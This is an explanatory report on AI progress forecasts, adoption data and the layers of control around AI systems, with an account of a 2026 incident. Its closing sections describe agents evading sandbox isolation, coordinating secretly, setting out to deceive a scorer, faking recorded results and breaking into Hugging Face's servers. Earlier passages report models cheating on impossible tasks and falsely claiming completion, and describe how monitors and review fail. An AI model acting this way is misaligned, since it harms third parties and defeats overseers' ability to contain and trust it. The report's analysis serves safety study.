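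The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates, but it was answering a different question. In a survey of April and May 2026, its median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) put it at 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a company could automate all its programming decades before AI met that standard. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

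Even when people agree on definitions, they disagree about how far gains on tasks with automatic checks carry over to work without them. If the gains carry over quickly, METR's trend can be taken almost at face value, and the Automated Coder is a step towards automating research as a whole. If they carry over slowly, AI companies may soon have extremely fast automated programmers but still depend on a limited number of people to decide what is worth programming. More data like OpenAI's would help settle this. Naam's argument would be much weaker if the horizon on employees' real tasks began to double every four months, while a long period of slow growth there would weaken the forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

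## How fast AI is spreading through work and the online world

A more capable model changes little outside the laboratory until people use it, and the steps between development and use take very different amounts of time. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, divides the process into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, uses law firms as an example. Building a new language model is invention. A company then releases a legal research tool that runs on the model, and law firms adopt it. Later still, a firm may reorganise its work around the tool, for example by giving its junior lawyers different tasks.

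Developing a new AI model now takes months, but a company can release it immediately by adding it to a product people already use. By OpenAI's count, its chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, and those who stayed received newer models without having to look for them. But weekly user counts are of little help in measuring the later steps in AI's spread, such as how heavily people use it, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as a programmer who works with the chatbot all day.

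### Why surveys of AI use disagree

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and for most of that period fewer than one in ten said yes. It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 17 per cent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results, shows that under the new wording the share rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 per cent in late July 2026 and 24.6 per cent at the start of October, or about seven percentage points in eleven months.

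That series has since ended. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, following an executive order, the bureau began asking businesses on 19 October whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the first two surveys, 24.2 and 25.0 per cent of businesses said they did, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people, though two surveys are too few to be sure.

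Payment data give much higher numbers. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), by Ramp, a company that handles business spending, put the share of businesses adopting AI at 46.6 per cent in January. By September, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). A payment is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but Ramp's data cover only its own customers and count a firm as an adopter even if it has just one subscription.

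Estimates of AI adoption depend even more on whether surveys count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025, in which 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right because about 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while those with 250 or more make up less than 1 per cent of firms but employ over half of all workers and use AI the most.

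Bick, Blandin and Deming provide more recent figures for individuals in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and its companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| What the question measures | Who is counted | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in any business function in the last two weeks | US businesses with employees | 24.6% | September to October 2026 | Kent Applied |
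| Payment for an AI product or service | Businesses | over 50% | September 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Generative AI use for any purpose | US adults aged 18 to 64 | 61.8% | second quarter of 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Generative AI use for one's job | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | 45.2% | second quarter of 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Daily generative AI use at work | US workers | 12% | November 2025 | Allen |

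Generative AI has reached users faster than the internet or the personal computer did. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years, and the personal computer after three. At work, though, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that generative AI had spread about as fast as the personal computer.

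The comparison somewhat favours AI. As The Decoder points out, computers and the internet cost more and needed more infrastructure, whereas anyone who already has both can use a chatbot for free. The comparison also leaves out how much people use AI. In late 2024, Bick and his co-authors estimated that generative AI assisted with only 1 to 7 per cent of all working hours.

### Firms use AI before they change how they work

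Most firms that have adopted AI use it in only a few business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, covers November 2025 to January 2026. Among firms using AI, 57 per cent had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, two-thirds used it only to support workers in their tasks, and 2 per cent had cut jobs because of it. South Dakota's labour secretary, Marcia Hultman, similarly says in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) that very few of the businesses she asks have built AI into their workflows.

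The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. AI use among them rose from 56 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent in 2026, but only 18 per cent of the users said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are not typical of small businesses and, if anything, are likely to be ahead of others in adopting AI.

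Larger companies are expanding their use of AI agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating earnings, about the same as the year before.

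Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations that regularly use AI, so they don't represent businesses in general. Few can know what their employer would have earned without AI. But if they are all exaggerating its benefits a little, the flat earnings figure is even more striking.

### How a large gain in coding becomes a small gain in software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced where such gains disappear. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They used data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help determine when each developer first used three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

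The economists matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing developers from the same date would have been misleading, because many who seem not to use AI use it privately. But anything else that changed between the two years could also affect the result, so they ran the same test on coding tools without AI and compared their estimate for autocomplete with an earlier field experiment.

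The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to a bottleneck. Somebody still has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it is ready, and that person has no more time than before.

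Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. The study's results fit a value of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that the two mostly need each other. For illustration, give them equal weight in a single stage of production:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the output of AI, H is human effort and Y is the finished work, and all three start at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If H stays at 1, doubling X raises Y by 21 per cent, and multiplying X by ten raises Y by 26 per cent. Beyond that, even unlimited code adds almost nothing.

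Review can become less of a bottleneck, though, if AI does some of it or writes code that needs less of it. The study contains signs of this. Autocomplete alone increased releases by 10 per cent, and agents working alongside the developer added another 20.

The economists also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any. The data can't show whether this is because many of the additional applications are poor or because people need time to find the good ones. They also leave out software that companies write for themselves. This could matter, since 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had used coding agents to build a software product or feature instead of buying it.

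### "AI as normal technology"

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

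An essay quoted in *Lab vs. Life* predicts that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades". Developers have to turn models into products that work reliably, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to reorganise. Electric motors are the standard historical example. Factories gained little from them until owners redesigned buildings and workflows, which took decades. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. As evidence, the essay points to the many systems in use that still rely on decades-old statistical methods, according to a summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*.

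If this is right, the second step of the four-step argument, that control adapts more slowly than AI, compares the wrong speeds. Safeguards would have to keep up with AI's use, which grows by a few percentage points a year, but could lag somewhat behind its capabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. This gives institutions many points at which to intervene. They apply this view even to hypothetical AI that improves itself, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

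The evidence on work mostly supports *AI as Normal Technology*. Firms have adopted AI steadily, but few have reorganised around it, and human review offsets much of the gain in the field where AI is strongest. Some critics disagree. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

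Average adoption across all firms is a poor guide to the uses of AI that matter most for safety. A hospital that introduces AI has to train its staff, check its liability and satisfy its regulators. A fraudster does none of this, and his victims can be harmed without adopting AI themselves. He can also tolerate a tool that usually fails, as long as each attempt takes little money or effort. AI agents shorten the delay in adoption further because they can use existing websites and command lines without anyone having to rebuild them. AI companies are also the first to use their own products. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already writes most of the company's code, while most American businesses have yet to use AI at all.

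Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people deploy AI in these cases too, so there are still places to intervene, such as bank checks on unusual payments. That is true, but it no longer shows that there is much time. They have since accepted a limit to their thesis. In November 2025 they joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and another *AI 2027* author in a statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It says that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do whatever people can. If companies built and deployed such a system in the near future, the statement says, it would not be normal. The remaining dispute is largely about whether that is likely to happen so soon.

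### What is measurable in the online world

By some counts, bots are already widespread online, but most of them have little to do with recent AI. The security company Imperva classed 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024 as automated, and 37 per cent as coming from malicious bots. Imperva sells protection against bots, and its data come mainly from its customers' sites. It also counts requests, and a program can request thousands of pages while a person reads one, so its figures don't show what share of visitors are bots. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, attributed only about 4 per cent of requests for web pages in 2025 to AI bots, excluding Google's main crawler.

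Measurements of AI-written text are less reliable. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025. The share it classed as AI-written rose to about half of new articles by late 2024, then levelled off. In Graphite's test, the detector wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of human-written articles, and no detector handles text well if a person and a model have both worked on it. The sample also reflects what people publish, which may differ a great deal from what they read.

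New books can be counted more reliably. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Researchers can count new titles directly, but they have to infer how many exist because of AI. As with the new applications, there is little reason to think demand has grown nearly as fast as supply.

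Agents that act on websites are the hardest to count. Cloudflare reported that page visits by AI bots answering users' questions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, but these bots usually only read the page. An agent that books a flight through its user's own browser and account can look just like the user. In a November 2025 lawsuit, Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the customer's permission and doesn't need to identify itself. While companies disagree about whether agents must identify themselves, estimates of the share of online actions taken by agents are not very reliable.

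Estimates of how widely people use AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, depend on whether one counts people or conversations. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025. Seventy-two per cent had tried an AI companion, and about half used one at least a few times a month. OpenAI and outside economists classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages that year and found that only 1.9 per cent were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent were games and role play. The survey relies on teenagers' own reports and a loose definition of a companion. The message data are better measurements, but they leave out apps built for companionship, where heavy users are most likely to be.

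Immersive virtual worlds have spread more slowly. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to reflect its plan to build its future around them. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked internal documents that Meta's main virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, against an original goal of 500,000. That figure is now old, but Meta's published accounts show that the division responsible lost about $17.7 billion in 2024. Roblox, a platform of games and virtual spaces that people mostly visit on phones and ordinary computers, reported over 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, though it counts accounts and one person can have several. Meta could release its virtual world as quickly as any other software, but adoption depended on people buying a headset and wanting to keep wearing it.

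## How people keep an AI system under control, and the limits of human attention

Reviewers slow the release of AI-written software, but they also protect its users because they can reject faulty or dangerous code. Their approval is one of six layers of control around an AI system. No layer is reliable alone, so developers combine them in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out |
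|---|---|---|
| Training | Examples and scores for good and bad behaviour | A model with certain tendencies |
| Testing before use | Trial tasks, some of them meant to provoke bad behaviour | An estimate of what the model can do and tends to do |
| Access and permissions | A list of what the job requires | Fixed limits on accounts, files, tools and spending |
| Monitoring | A record of the system's actions | A block, an alert or nothing |
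| Human approval | A proposed action and the reasons for it | A yes, a no or a question |
| Stopping and undoing | A decision to halt, with logs and backups | A halted system and whatever people can restore |

### Where each layer comes under strain

Training shapes the system's own tendencies, while the later layers only contain them. Training needs no one's attention once the model is in use, and every copy of the model has the same good habits and the same flaws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

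Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, is much less confident. In the lectures he published with Wiblin, he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Such tests are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, but Bowkis and colleagues think these behaviours get worse as tasks get harder.

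Testing before use can find common faults but easily misses rare ones. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 100,000 actions. A test of 10,000 actions would miss the problem about nine times in ten. If a company then ran 30,000 copies, each taking one action a minute, the harmful act would happen about every three minutes. More capable models also often recognise when they are being tested, and testers have to keep inventing harder tasks. Companies still base important decisions on test results, because their own rules require stronger safeguards when a model reaches set levels of capability.

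Permissions are the control that depends least on anyone's judgement in the moment. An agent without a password for the payroll system cannot pay the wrong person, however fast it works. But agents need access to be useful, and longer jobs need more of it. With thousands of agents, someone must keep thousands of permissions up to date, and granting too much access is quicker than working out exactly what each job needs. A more capable system may also find a way around its limits that the person who set them never considered, and in 2026 some agents did get past their limits.

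Monitoring can be online or offline. An online monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can block it, but has only seconds to decide. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards and can look for patterns that develop slowly or across several agents. By then the action has happened, so delay matters more the faster the agents work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three measures Anthropic uses to judge its own monitoring: how much of the activity it covers, how long it takes, and what share of cases it escalates. A company could do well on all three and still miss dangerous behaviour that its monitor does not recognise.

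Requiring human approval lets a person stop an action before it takes effect, but approving every step takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarises the company's analysis of millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The time the agent worked on its own nearly doubled over three months. Experienced users gave it more freedom but also monitored it actively, so they had partly replaced approval with monitoring. The company recommends that policymakers make sure people can intervene, but avoid rigid controls. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in that advice, though requiring people to approve hundreds of actions a day probably wouldn't make them read more carefully. As agents take on more specialised work, the person approving it may also have to rely on the agent's own explanation.

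The last layer is stopping the system and undoing its work. An engineer can end a process, revoke its passwords and restore files from a backup, but can't unsend an email or make a published secret private again. If many agents have built on one another's work, engineers must first find out which results depend on the faulty one, and a business that relies on the agents may hesitate to switch them all off. Christiano says that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He is thinking mainly of systems that resist, but these practical obstacles can delay a shutdown even when the system doesn't resist.

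### How a review backlog grows

Monitoring and approval often end with a person reading something. A backlog grows whenever flagged actions arrive faster than reviewers clear them, so the number of reviewers needed just to keep up is

reviewers = agents × actions per minute × share flagged × minutes per review

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If each agent took one action a minute, a monitor flagged one action in a thousand, and a person needed five minutes to review each flag, the agents would produce 30 flags a minute and the company would need 150 reviewers on duty around the clock. With a 40-hour week, filling those posts would take about 630 people, not counting holiday cover.

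If only 100 reviewers are on duty, they clear 20 flags a minute and the backlog grows by ten a minute, or 14,400 a day. If they take the flags in order, an action flagged at the end of the first day waits 12 hours for review, and the agent could take another 720 actions in that time. Even 150 reviewers would sometimes fall behind, because flags arrive in bursts.

Doubling any of the four quantities doubles the number of reviewers needed. Doubling both the number of agents and their speed quadruples it, to 600 working at every hour. Better models might lower the share of flagged actions, but they might also do more complicated work that takes longer than five minutes to review.

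Two of the assumptions are close to Anthropic's published figures. The company counted more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about three decisions every four minutes. According to Infobae, Anthropic's offline monitor flags one or two cases in every 1,000, although each case may be a record of a longer stretch of work rather than a single action.

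Anthropic avoids the backlog by having software do most of the reviewing. Its online monitor screens every action on the platform and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. The offline system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If each transcript took five minutes to read, people would need more than 8,000 hours a week to read all the flagged ones and about four hours to read the 50.

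Software therefore sets aside 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts before anyone sees them. That may be reasonable, since most flags could be false alarms, but outsiders can't check. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of simulated attacks that their monitoring sends to human reviewers.

### When code outgrew its reviewers

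*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose reviewers faced this kind of overload. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | By the end of the study |
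|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its level in early 2025. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting the tools multiplied output by 1.46. They also tested whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

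The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The percentages in the table don't show this growth. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. The number that drew a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99.

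He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, despite the slip from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden drop in software quality, but they are weak evidence about the quality of review, because a reviewer who approves everything would also produce a high merge rate. A revert records a fault only if someone notices it and undoes the change, and faults can stay hidden for years. Neither measure captures security holes, service failures or code that later programmers will struggle to maintain. Review may have worsened in ways these measures miss, or many of the old human reviews may have added little, in which case the company lost little by dropping them.

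The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on developers' spending on AI tools and many new code repositories. He and colleagues consider its gain in output an upper bound for the industry. Their findings on review may apply more widely, since the shortage of reviewers came from the volume of code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as well.

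### How closely people check automated work

Publicly available code shows a similar decline in human review, though the pattern is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI as much as how reviewers treat AI-written code. The drop was sharper among "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many agents at once. Human review of their code fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30 per cent.

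*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Developers who did not own the code they were changing got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members of the project did. The paper calls this result counter-intuitive, as one would expect outsiders' work to be checked more.

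AI-written code can take people more effort to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds did not change, but AI-authored pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites research in which the people involved often steered the agent rather than checking its code independently. A record of human involvement may therefore overstate how much the code was checked.

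He and colleagues connect their results with older automation research on the risk that operators who cannot keep up with a machine will come to rely on it too much. The silent approvals in their data look like an example. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Still, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has no reason to comment. None of these studies measured how many errors reviewers missed. To measure this, researchers would have to plant known faults in the code and count how many the reviewers caught.

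### Automating the work of control

If human attention is scarce, AI could do more of the work of controlling AI systems. A company that doubles its agents can double its AI monitors the same afternoon, but not its human reviewers. AI might also improve the first layer, training, by finding ways to make other models safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten known failures, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

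Their automated researchers were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

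A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model with all of Anthropic's safety training. A weaker system can apparently do useful work on a stronger one, at least when the faults are already known.

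Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced human researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The automated researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans covered. But the humans could not see their results and try again, whereas the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. The study therefore shows that agents can try many more ideas, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for the humans, but not that AI is better than people at this research.

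Other limits matter more for control. All ten failures had public tests, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks. Harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower and more expensive. Cheating was detected in 2.4 per cent of the automated researchers' attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to hide the cheating. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models they used.

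Companies must also devote computing power to automation on this scale. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. Safety work's share was about 12 per cent for the research that AI itself carried out. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj also reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing many chips.

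### Why it is hard to trust AI to check AI

In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. Using one model for both research and checking is convenient, but the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

A shared blind spot can make a group of AI monitors much less reliable. Suppose three monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same action only about one time in 1,000. But if 2 per cent of harmful actions fall into a blind spot they share, and each monitor still misses 10 per cent overall, all three miss about one in 50, roughly twenty times as many. Adding more copies of the monitor barely helps, because every copy has the same blind spot.

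Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, extend this worry from single actions to the whole judgement that a new model is safe. Their argument, which does not assume that the AI systems doing the research are sabotaging anything, starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a good test result implies about behaviour in real use. If people reward AI for answers that look right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. AI also makes mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.

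Human researchers also make errors that go unnoticed, but science usually corrects them when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, since a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They think developers could either train AI on work that people can check and hope its good behaviour carries over to work they can't check, or break a hard judgement into smaller parts that people can assess. Neither approach is ready, because the first requires predicting how a model will behave where no one can grade it, and in the second someone must still combine the parts, and the errors in them may be related.

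Chen and colleagues largely accept this boundary. They chose failures that have fixed benchmarks partly because mistakes on them are less likely to go unnoticed, and they propose that people choose or build the tests while agents search for methods that pass them. This would save a great deal of human attention, but the agents couldn't work on failures too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

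## When AI systems went beyond their limits in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers, while they were working on a test. The test was for something else, and OpenAI had no test for this behaviour until it wrote one afterwards. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August, and three outside investigators published theirs the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

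### How a test became an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a program. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it had turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

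Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the rest and unable to communicate with them. On the evening of 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas on an internal server that the others also used. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, and one agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others.

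Within hours the agents had worked out what the flags had to be. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping that private data there would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's simpler account is that they were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

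Early on 11 July an agent obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board soon joined in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours their access grew from one worker, a program that processes datasets, to administrator level across several clusters of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 workers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

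Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs. This can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the customer content the agents reached consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. The agents also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software that never went into use. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the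 intrusion to law enforcement.

### What the agents wrote while they did it

Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. But one agent refused to take part, another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset.

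Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents faked some of the recorded results of their own actions. The fakes the researchers found were small tests of ways to fool the scorer, and there were only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

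The investigation had limits. It lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, mainly covered 7 to 13 July, and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI did not pay for the work but could remove non-public information from the published text. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately.

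### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with help from AI that sorts security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. Safeguards on the commercial models it first tried blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible but did not know whose it was.

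OpenAI could have known much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the technical report as a record of signals that the company missed or did not act on. The main ones were these:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on the shared server. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
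- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and to the message board, but advised that the test need not stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages.

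OpenAI closed the routes it had found, rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight, about three hours after the start of the first run that Wijk and colleagues studied.

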